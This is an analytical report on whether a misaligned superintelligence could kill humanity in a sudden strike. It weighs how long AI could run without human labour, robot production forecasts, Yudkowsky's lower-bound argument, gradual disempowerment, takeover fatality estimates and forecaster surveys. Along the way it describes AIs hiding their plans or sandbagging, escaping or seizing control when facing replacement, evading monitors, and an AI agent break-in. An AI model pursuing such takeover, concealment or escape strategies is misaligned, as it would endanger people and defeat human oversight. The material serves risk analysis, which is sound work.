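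Data centres have diesel generators for emergencies, but these need attention too. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) says the generators at places like hospitals and military bases fail 40 per cent of the time, and that most would run for at most one or two days without somebody to refuel them and check the oil. If data centres' generators are similar, a typical data centre would have electricity for two or three days after a sudden strike. One with its own gas turbines would depend on the pressure in the pipeline, which Una's experts expected to last one to three days. National Geographic thought a system with solar panels, batteries and automatic controls might run by itself for weeks or possibly years.

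These are informed guesses, since no country has ever tried leaving its grid unattended. IEEE Spectrum's *Powering Through the Pandemic* describes grid operators' fears during Covid-19 that plants and power lines could become damaged or unusable if huge numbers of essential workers fell ill. The body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid warned that the grid might no longer be able to safely supply even customers with guaranteed service, according to E&E News' *'Abnormal system.' Grid operators brace for the worst*, though it had found no deterioration at that point. These fears were about losing some workers, whereas a sudden strike would kill all of them.

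### Why a pandemic isn't enough for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky accepts that the AI would need a replacement for human labour. In December 2023, during the dispute about "covalently bonded" machines, a commenter suggested he talk about engineered pandemics, which people find easier to believe in. He replied that a pandemic could not replace nanotechnology in his argument, because a superintelligence would need its own manufacturing before it made sense to kill the people who keep its computers switched on.

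His preferred example was algae, which he described as solar-powered factories that already copy themselves. An AI that could repurpose algae to build computers would no longer need people. He also worried that talk of pandemics would make readers imagine a film in which the heroes beat the disease and hunt down the AI's hiding place.

The version of the scenario that is easier to believe, in which a disease kills everyone, leaves the AI with no one to repair its electrical transformers. The version that solves the supply problem depends on the disputed machines. Critics who show only that these machines would make poor weapons haven't settled whether the AI could keep running, and neither have supporters who propose another way to kill people.

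He was a little more flexible later in the same exchange, saying that a moderately intelligent AI could not use existing robots to rebuild a collapsed world economy, but that he rather expected a superintelligence could. If so, the AI might not need nanotechnology, but it would have to rely on the robots that already existed, and most mobile robots are vacuum cleaners. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world produced about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, but only about 16,000 humanoid ones.

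### Starting again from a solar panel

In another online debate, one participant described how little an AI might need to keep running. In this scenario, everyone drops dead, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots it controls remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses, and each set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair one another. Solar panels last about 30 years, and the participant thought carefully kept processors could also last for decades, far longer than AI Impacts assumes. Eventually the AI learns to make chips with equipment too simple and slow for any company to use profitably.

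The opponent argued that power stations would break down within weeks, but conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild "painfully and slowly".

Success would depend on how fast the robots multiplied compared with how fast everything else wore out. Going from two robots to ten million takes about 22 doublings. If the number doubled every six months, that would take 11 years, well within the life of the panels. If it doubled every two years, it would take 44 years, and most of the original panels would have stopped working by then. If the AI began with the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, it would need only nine or ten doublings, or about 19 years at the slower rate.

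This is a good answer to the claim that killing everyone would certainly doom the AI. But it assumes that the AI fits on one chip, that its robots can build other robots out of scrap, and that nobody survives. The weaker the AI is after the strike, the closer the strike has to come to killing everyone. An AI with two robots and a solar panel could hardly hunt down 800,000 people, and a few of them could end its recovery by smashing its equipment.

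AI Impacts also questions why the AI would take the risk. It could not be confident of rebuilding its supply chain until it had tested the necessary skills, and people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. One reader objected that the group had overstated these problems because it had not really tried to think like an AI determined to solve them. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

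### How many people does an AI need?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It is a set of AI systems, with all their chips, robots and power stations, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She argued that AIs would have to reach this point before killing everyone, or they would be "taking themselves down with us". Her definition requires growth as well as survival, so an AI whose only goal was to keep running might manage without people somewhat earlier.

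She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, including miners and repair crews. If the figure were 40 million, an AI that used a disease to kill everyone else would have to spare about one person in 200, and those spared would have to be the right people in the right places. In Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, survivors who depend on the AI for treatment provide its labour. AI Impacts thinks that getting everyone with the relevant skills to cooperate would be much harder than persuading a small chosen group.

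The number of people an AI needs should fall as machines take over more of the work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra says that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. Lee expects that, a decade or more before robots can do everything, an AI could run a society by giving people instructions through earpieces. He doubts that a thousand people would be enough even then, because the jobs are scattered and someone would have to be at a mine in Chile, for example, if the AI needed something from it.

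### Robots that people build willingly

An AI could avoid this problem by waiting until people had built its replacement workforce for their own reasons, as happens in *AI 2027*. The length of the wait would depend on industry, and several people have recently tried to estimate it.

Denain and Rivière, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, suppose that robots suddenly become so useful at the end of 2027 that funding doesn't limit production. Factories take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision gearboxes for the joints, and current world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and mostly leave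 out robots that help build more robots.

By comparison, the factories in *AI 2027* make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, which is above Denain and Rivière's plausible range and two years earlier. The story's superintelligent managers could explain some of the difference, but gearbox factories would still take time to build.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) focuses on the part that Denain and Rivière leave out. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and reinvested everything they made. He found that its physical output would double about once a year. He assumes that AI can already do any human job at a competitive cost, but he assumes no new science or superintelligence.

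An earlier, more technical article in Binder's series, *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, calculates that the economy would still double in just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, he allows for quicker methods of production and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. One reader of the first article thought advanced chip factories might prevent such rapid growth. Binder doubted this but admitted he hadn't looked into chips in detail.

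Today's economy is not set up to grow this way, and changing it would take time. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double after human-level AI arrives, and electricity generation to take about four years.

Neither study estimates when an AI could do without people. Cotra thinks it could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

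| Source | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Robots become very useful by the end of 2027 |
| Binder | Output doubles about once a year, after a transition of several years | AI can already do all human work |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI more likely than not by 2036 | AI gets much cleverer while companies automate its supply chain |
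| Lee | Self-sufficient AI in about 50 years | Physical technology spreads slowly |

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about whether robots are held back by their minds or their bodies. Cotra suspects the limit is their minds, which AI is improving quickly. Binder agrees, noting that machines remotely controlled by people have done skilled work since the late 1940s. Lee thinks human hands are still far better than robotic ones, and that robots break down too often. He gives the example of a company whose delivery robots worked well on a university campus six years ago and seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

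The number of robots in use depends heavily on how long each one lasts. If factories make 10 million a year and each lasts five years, the number in use can reach 50 million. If each lasts one year, it stops at 10 million, and if each lasts a week, it stops at about 190,000. A robot that worked around the clock could put in about as many hours as four full-time employees, so 10 million robots might be just enough to replace 40 million people, provided the robots did nothing else and were as good at the work.

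Lee also thinks that if every employee in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, everyone else might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on these workers' unwritten knowledge because it would be profitable, and expects later systems to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines instead, and she finds it hard to call this very unlikely.

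### Almost automated is not enough

Binder argues that a few jobs that machines can't do would not hold back growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people whose tasks had been automated could move to the remaining ones.

An economy that is 95 per cent automated still depends completely on people if the remaining work includes replacing a part that the power station can't run without. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing all the humans from any major sector today would cut its output by 100 per cent, however many machines it has. She uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines can produce anything at all by themselves, even slowly and badly.

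That point may pass unnoticed, since no company would hand everything over to machines that could barely cope. She expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and it isn't clear how replaceable the remaining people are. The AI might be unsure too. Running a mostly automated economy would let it practise nearly every job in the open, but not the jobs people still did, which it would have to take over after an attack.

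### What people would see

An industrial build-up on this scale would be impossible to miss, so everyone would know the robots existed even if the workers making them suspected nothing. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet of factory space (about 10 square kilometres) and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers.

People would probably welcome a robot workforce. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. He expects countries to find such profits very hard to refuse, because any country that refused them would fall behind the others. An AI with hostile plans could therefore get the workforce it needed to replace people by doing what its owners asked.

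The claim of "no warning" is narrower in this version. People might still not know that an attack was coming, because friendly and hostile AIs would want the same factories. But people would have years to see AI becoming able to run without them, and they could measure its progress. Cotra would like researchers to map everything that AI systems depend on and track how many people could die without affecting those systems. Governments could also insist on keeping people in essential jobs, though the competition Binder describes would make that expensive.

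AI Impacts seems right that an AI would struggle to hide preparations for running without people, but those preparations may not be recognizable as such. For the AI to succeed, people would still have to misjudge its intentions for several years while they had some power to stop it.

### Might it strike anyway?

Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND listed the ability to keep going without people among the four things an AI would need to cause extinction. Strictly, it needs this ability only if killing everyone takes a long time or it cares about what happens afterwards. AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would care, because it has to survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize resources, and so less reason to kill people. The group still thinks murder-suicide by an AI deserves some attention, since people sometimes commit it.

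An AI about to be replaced might try to escape or seize control despite terrible odds, but that would not give it a reason to kill everybody, because it would be less likely to survive without the people who run the power stations. Knowingly destroying itself along with humanity makes more sense for an AI that wants people dead as an end in itself, or that believes another machine will outlast it and pursue its goals.

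A mistake seems at least as plausible. An AI could overestimate what its robots could do, or overlook a job that only a few technicians knew how to do, and discover this after they were dead. Its failure would come too late if it had killed everyone, but any survivors might no longer be hunted after a few days.

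## Does the case for extinction risk depend on a sudden strike?

Many writers who fear that AI will cause human extinction would still fear it if a sudden strike were impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, expect an AI to use up the Earth for its own purposes, which could take years. But some arguments for extinction depend on the strike, so refuting it weakens some arguments more than others.

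| Use of the story | What the writer claims | What evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Losing to an AI could look something like this | Separate reasons to expect people to lose |
| Proof that a route exists | At least one plan would kill everyone | Good grounds for thinking that every step of the plan works |
| Lower bound | A superintelligence could do at least this well | The same grounds, and reason to think the AI could get into a position to use the plan |
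| Prediction | This will probably happen | Reasons to think it more likely than everything else that might happen, including futures in which nobody dies |

Karnofsky uses stories as illustrations in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on Cold Takes. He describes the piece as more about "visualizing possibilities" than about providing arguments, and he sends readers elsewhere for those. A mistake in one of the stories therefore does little damage to his case, but the stories don't add any evidence to it either.

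A scenario can show that some route to extinction exists even if that scenario is very unlikely to happen. One commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay about how AI might defeat humanity, distinguishes forecasting from "exploratory engineering", which works out what would be possible under stated assumptions, even ones that almost nobody expects to hold. Drexler's studies of nanotechnology are examples. A critic can seriously challenge such a study by showing that the machine it describes wouldn't work, but not by showing that nobody will build it.

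People often disagree afterwards about whether a writer was forecasting a sudden strike or preparing for the worst case. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one reader remembers finding it completely implausible, around 2018, that an AI would improve itself within days or months before anything comparable had appeared. People now say that MIRI never predicted this and only declined to rule it out. The reader isn't sure whether that is true, but says that trusting MIRI's writing would have led to bad predictions. Another commenter replies that Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter was openly undecided about speed, and stressed the fastest plausible cases because people needed to be able to deal with them. Both could be right, since preparing for the worst case is sensible, but readers who hear mostly about it will naturally take it for a forecast.

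### The lower-bound argument

Yudkowsky calls his plan a lower bound, so the strike matters more to his argument than an illustration would. Call the plan P, and let s(P) be the chance that it would succeed if a superintelligence tried it. The AI can choose P, since Yudkowsky has published it, or anything else it can think of. If it wants to kill everyone and chooses well, it will pick some plan Q for which

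s(Q) ≥ s(P).

This lower bound is hard to dispute, but its usefulness depends on the value of s(P). If s(P) is 95 per cent, the AI almost certainly has a way to win, whereas a value of zero adds no information, since every probability is at least zero. A chemist's doubt that the machines could exist therefore matters to the argument, because it is a reason to lower s(P).

Yudkowsky also makes a broader claim. According to MIRI's co-founder, a powerful enough mind with a reasonable channel to the outside world would have little difficulty becoming overwhelmingly strong without human infrastructure, and nanotechnology is only his usual example. Someone who accepts this can give up P and expect the AI to find something else. The AI's overall chance of having a winning plan is then

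p + (1 − p) × q,

where p is the chance that P would work and q is the chance that, if it wouldn't, the AI would find another plan that does.

| Chance that P works | Overall, if q is 10% | Overall, if q is 50% | Overall, if q is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| 5% | 15% | 53% | 91% |

The value of q matters little to someone who thinks P will probably work, but for someone who gives P only a 5 per cent chance, the case for extinction risk depends almost entirely on q. The lower-bound argument does not help estimate q.

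q should also depend on why P fails. If diamond-like material is unsuitable, another material might work. But if nobody can design unfamiliar machines without years of experiments, most other plans that involve such machines will be delayed too.

A sound lower bound on what an AI could do would show that the AI can win, but not that everyone will die in the same second. If a sudden strike has a 95 per cent chance of working and another plan has a 99 per cent chance of working over ten years, a patient AI should choose the slower plan. The sudden strike can therefore support a belief in extinction even if extinction is unlikely to happen that way.

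The same reasoning can help the defenders. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is right to be open-minded about what future AI systems might invent to cause trouble, but is much less open-minded about what future humans might invent to prevent it. If someone today can describe a defence that would work, later researchers with better tools should be able to do at least as well. This argument has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's, because it helps only if the described defence would work. Defenders also have to stop every plan, while an attacker needs only one to succeed. However, a plan to kill every human has to work in a great many places.

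### Losing to a better chess player

When critics ask exactly how an AI would win, defenders of the case for extinction risk often answer with an analogy to chess. A beginner who plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be almost certain of losing even though he can't predict which moves will beat him. If he could predict them, he would be as good as Stockfish.

Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points, and a player rated 800 points above should score about 99 per cent. Anyone can make this forecast from the ratings without knowing how the pieces move. By the same reasoning, it is unfair to demand the details of an AI's attack before believing that it would succeed.

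The forecast works because people have records of a vast number of chess games, but no such records exist for contests between superintelligences and humanity. It also works only because chess gives the stronger player enough chances to use their skill. Even a superintelligence can't beat a child who plays noughts and crosses correctly, because either player can force a draw. Stockfish can't win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

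Unlike chess players, who start with equal pieces and know all the rules, an AI would start with few resources of its own in a world where people control the power stations, laboratories and weapons. Nobody knows everything that engineering allows, so the AI might discover methods that people don't know exist, but the self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's plan may also be impossible. People would have their own AI systems too, although those might side with the AI against them.

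Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that the AI would persuade people to hand over their pieces, and that unknown rules favour whoever learns faster. Both points are reasonable, but collecting enough pieces would probably take time and leave traces. The analogy therefore gives some support to the belief that people would eventually lose to a much cleverer opponent, but very little to the belief that they would lose in a single move.

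Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the conflict to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. A modern army has better weapons as well as better ideas, so the comparison depends on whether an AI could get the weapons. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the Lawfare review of their book, objects that intelligence isn't the same as power.

### Why a good story is less likely

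Adding an event to a forecast can never make it more probable. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A, which can't be more than one.

Yet people often find the longer story easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others about the same break combined with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, even though their scenario could not happen without the break happening too. The invasion provided a reason for the break, and an event with a reason is easier to imagine. Yudkowsky himself retold this experiment in 2008, in a chapter on biases in thinking about global risks.

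He and Soares give a similar warning about Sable, the AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online companion, they say they value stories because stories can be compelling in ways that "dry reason cannot", but they caution readers against getting too fixated on one narrative. They expect many different paths to end in the same place.

Many paths to extinction can add up to a high probability, but only if each is likely enough. Thirty mutually exclusive paths with a 2 per cent chance each give a total of 60 per cent, while 30 with a 0.1 per cent chance each give only 3 per cent. Any premise the paths share also limits the total. If all 30 require a misaligned AI capable of defeating humanity, and there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone will ever build one, the total can't exceed 10 per cent, however many paths are added.

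A critic who refutes one scenario removes only that scenario's share of the risk, unless the reason it fails also applies to others. People who believe in the risk need separate evidence for any general claim that all the possible paths lead to extinction.

### Could anything prove it wrong?

The most common complaint about that evidence comes from *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The three founded Mechanize to automate human work, and say critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They mostly attack Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of why AI systems would have alien goals, and say little about how a strike would work.

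Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about the weaker systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, since demanding evidence from the superintelligence itself would be unreasonable. If the theory makes no such predictions, they say, no observation can count against it until it is too late. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that developers trained these systems to sound friendly, so friendly words are weak evidence about what is going on inside them. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be trying to poison everybody. Nobody can disprove the suspicion, they say, but it isn't plausible without specific evidence.

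The comparison is weaker than it seems, because people know from long experience that colleagues almost never poison one another, and they have no such experience with superintelligence. But Barnett and his co-authors are right that if the reply is correct and friendly behaviour is poor evidence of good motives, it still isn't evidence of bad ones. Great confidence in doom therefore needs some other basis.

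Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing systems, including AI models that cheated on coding tasks and one that praised Hitler. Barnett and his co-authors answer that cheating and antisemitism are human failings, which models could have learned from the human writing they were trained on. This explains the examples without any alien drives, but it is less comforting than they suggest, because people with ordinary human drives have tried to seize power and kill their enemies.

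The complaint applies to only some parts of the sudden-strike scenario. Chemists can test whether tools can place atoms reliably, as the recent experiments on silicon did. Researchers can also learn how many experiments an AI needs to design something new. But nobody can easily test the claim that a well-behaved AI is only waiting for its chance, if it would behave the same way whether or not the claim were true.

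Someone who expects AI systems to become extremely capable and remain harmless has a similar problem. That forecast and the forecast of sudden extinction both fit many quiet years, and we could observe a difference only at the end. If there are years between now and then, the useful evidence will therefore come from them.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp change from AI that is too weak to kill everyone to AI that would succeed if it tried, which would mean that all the safety measures have to work the first time. Barnett and his co-authors see no reason to expect this. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world either. If AI systems spend years in that middle range, people will see failed attempts and can fix what caused them. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that gradual progress would help. They compare AI systems to captive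 dragons, which will one day be able to kill their keepers however slowly they grow. But slow growth would help if the keepers could learn from the harm the dragons did while they were small.

Kraus also questions the clean line. He thinks the case for doom rests on three matters that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle.

- **How hard is it to give an AI the right goals?** Kraus thinks the comparisons they use to show that it is extremely hard, including space probes and nuclear reactors, could mislead. He also thinks AI systems might help researchers solve the problem.
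- **Would a misaligned AI succeed?** He reads the obstacles that Sable overcomes as a list of chances to stop it. A company with better security might prevent the AI from copying itself, and cheap AI models could watch a more powerful one for signs of malice.
- **What will happen first?** Sable can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing. It starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI.

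Whether a sudden strike is feasible matters mainly for the second question. If it is, most of Kraus's obstacles would come too late. If it isn't, a misaligned AI could still win more slowly, but it would have to overcome people who had begun to notice it.

The break-in at Hugging Face, seven months after Kraus's review, partly fits both accounts. The attack lasted for days, so people can be as careless as the story supposes, but they did work out that AI agents were responsible. Kraus calls himself uncertain rather than sceptical, and thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

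### Disasters without a strike

Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and mistakenly conclude that there is no existential risk. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. People could make the same mistake about the sudden strike if they decide that an attack with microscopic weapons is absurd and dismiss the other dangers too.

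Karnofsky's scenario relies on the number of AIs rather than on superior technology. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first AI with human-level abilities could use the same computers to run many copies. On Cold Takes he estimates that they could run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. He takes his figures from a projection by Cotra and assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036.

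These AIs would behave well most of the time, like a population that doesn't revolt until it sees a chance to win. They would need somewhere safe to keep their servers, perhaps with help from human allies they had bribed or threatened. Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by shutting down servers. He also asks readers to suppose that AI systems will work together against humanity "for some weird reason". He is assessing whether they could win, and other parts of his series deal with whether they would want to.

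*Stuxnet, not Skynet* takes its name from a computer worm that fed false readings to technicians at an Iranian nuclear site. It argues that an AI wouldn't need "magical" technology to kill everyone, because people would willingly automate their economies and armies, and the AI would control what they saw on their screens. Killing them would then be comparatively easy. The essay draws a comparison with chimpanzees, whose numbers it says have fallen by 80 per cent in about a century through hunting, disease and the loss of their forests, even though killing them is illegal and nobody planned to wipe them out.

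One commenter thinks this story supports a different policy from the one its author wants. If the AI needs robot factories, armed drones and automated laboratories, people can keep control of those without limiting how clever AI becomes. The reply is that a very persuasive AI could talk people out of keeping that control. That may be true, but a writer who describes a slow takeover still has to explain why people don't respond for years, which is unnecessary for a sudden strike because people have no time to respond.

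In his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", Christiano argues that the trouble begins with systems that appear to work. AI makes it easier to achieve whatever people can measure, such as reported profits or recorded crimes, and those measures drift away from what people wanted. Each system is useful enough that nobody wants to switch it off, and society slowly loses the ability to change course. In a more violent version he also describes, some AI systems have learned to seek influence. They cooperate while it benefits them, until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster causes many automated systems to fail together and people can't regain control.

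His reply to "AGI Ruin" also gives a reason to doubt that an AI could hide its abilities until the last moment. Developers constantly train AI systems to do things that look impressive, and this training should weed out any system that deliberately underperforms. People would therefore have seen an AI do something only slightly less remarkable before any AI could develop nanotechnology. This argument seems convincing for skills that developers train and test, but less so for skills they don't measure, or for an AI that does impressive work and hides only its plans.

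The sudden strike is an extreme case of what Kasirzadeh calls a "decisive" risk, an abrupt catastrophe caused by an advanced AI. Refuting it provides almost no evidence about "accumulative" risk, a slow path to collapse that doesn't require a superintelligence or a plan.

"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, those institutions can carry on while responding less and less to human wishes. The problems reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and its laws may then favour those companies further. Anyone who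 holds back from using AI is at a disadvantage against competitors who don't.

This account doesn't require secrecy or new weapons, but its path to extinction is less direct. Its proponents have to explain why institutions that no longer need people would stop keeping them alive, and why people would not use their remaining power to prevent this. The authors think this loss of influence could end in extinction, but it could also leave people alive and powerless. Like Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, it is a stronger argument for permanent loss of control than for everyone's death.

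All of these accounts could unfold quickly by everyday standards. Christiano thinks AI may go from only doing research to controlling everything, with armed robots everywhere, in less than a year. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* who had recently spoken to him reports that he now gives only a 40 per cent chance to a "slow" takeoff, meaning a smooth climb, which he used to think more likely than not. If this second-hand account is right, the best-known defender of gradual progress has moved somewhat closer to Yudkowsky on speed, though not necessarily on nanotechnology.

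### Would a takeover kill everyone?

An AI that had already taken control would not need surprise, so the number of deaths would depend on its goals. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then living will die on average, and there is about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within 300 years. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

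He considers three ways people might die. The AI's industry might expand until the planet is uninhabitable, which he thinks has a 15 per cent chance of causing extinction. The AI might want people dead, which adds about 4 per cent. Or it might kill them to win or keep power, which he thinks has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction if industrial expansion doesn't. This last group includes slower campaigns as well as a sudden strike, so a sudden strike accounts for at most about a fifth of the extinction risk in his estimate.

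Greenblatt thinks many AIs would spare people because doing so would take so little. He estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that, as might one that hoped to trade with another civilisation that cared about them. He gives an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have some small motive of this kind and a 20 per cent chance that the motive wouldn't be enough, so it would save people from industrial expansion about 70 per cent of the time.

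In Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden strike, an AI loses almost nothing by waiting, so it can prepare until it is nearly certain to win. Such an AI would also lose almost nothing by leaving people alive once they were no longer a threat. An impatient AI might consider both losses too large. Yudkowsky can answer that the AI would still need some reason to spare people, however little it lost by doing so, and that an AI with no interest in people would have none.

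A reader of Greenblatt's notes makes a similar objection, putting the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader argues that developers who could make an AI care about people could probably also have prevented the takeover. If Greenblatt used 12 per cent instead of 85, the estimated chance that small motives would save people would fall to about 10 per cent. The two disagree about what an AI would want, and neither argument depends much on whether a sudden strike is possible.

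### What forecasters disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how sceptical and worried forecasters studied one another's arguments for eight weeks in spring 2023 and hardly changed their minds. The researchers recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe this century very unlikely and 11 who thought it fairly likely. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were all experts, referred by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical worried participant spent 31.

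| Median answer | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

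The worried group's final estimate is about 170 times the sceptics' for 2100, but only a third higher over 1,000 years. This suggests that the two groups disagree more about when AI will become dangerous than about whether it ever will. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years.

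But the 1,000-year question also covers more kinds of harm. For 2100, the researchers counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy. The 1,000-year question also includes the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. Some of the narrowing must come from this broader definition, but the published medians don't show how much.

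The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Sceptics said demonstrations of this kind would persuade them more than theory. They gave their forecasts more than three years before the break-in at Hugging Face, so they might answer differently now.

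One of the main disagreements between the groups in the study was whether an advanced AI would still find it hard to kill everyone. They also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. The mechanics of extinction therefore affect people's estimates of the risk, though the study doesn't show by how much.

Participants approached these questions from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction seem unlikely. Worried participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on debates about AI in a popular podcast, similarly traces disagreement about existential risk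 to beliefs about cause and effect, mainly about whether designers determine what a complex system does or its behaviour emerges in ways they didn't plan.

The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. It also doesn't measure belief in a sudden strike, because its definition of catastrophe doesn't specify how quickly people die. One reader of the results thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes, and found the emphasis on extinction confusing.

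General surveys of extinction risk also don't show how much of the risk people attribute to a sudden strike. Suppose two people both put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 per cent, but one puts the chance of extinction from a sudden strike at 9 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent. A survey would record the same answer for both. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask how likely a takeover is, how likely extinction is after one, and how long the dying would take.
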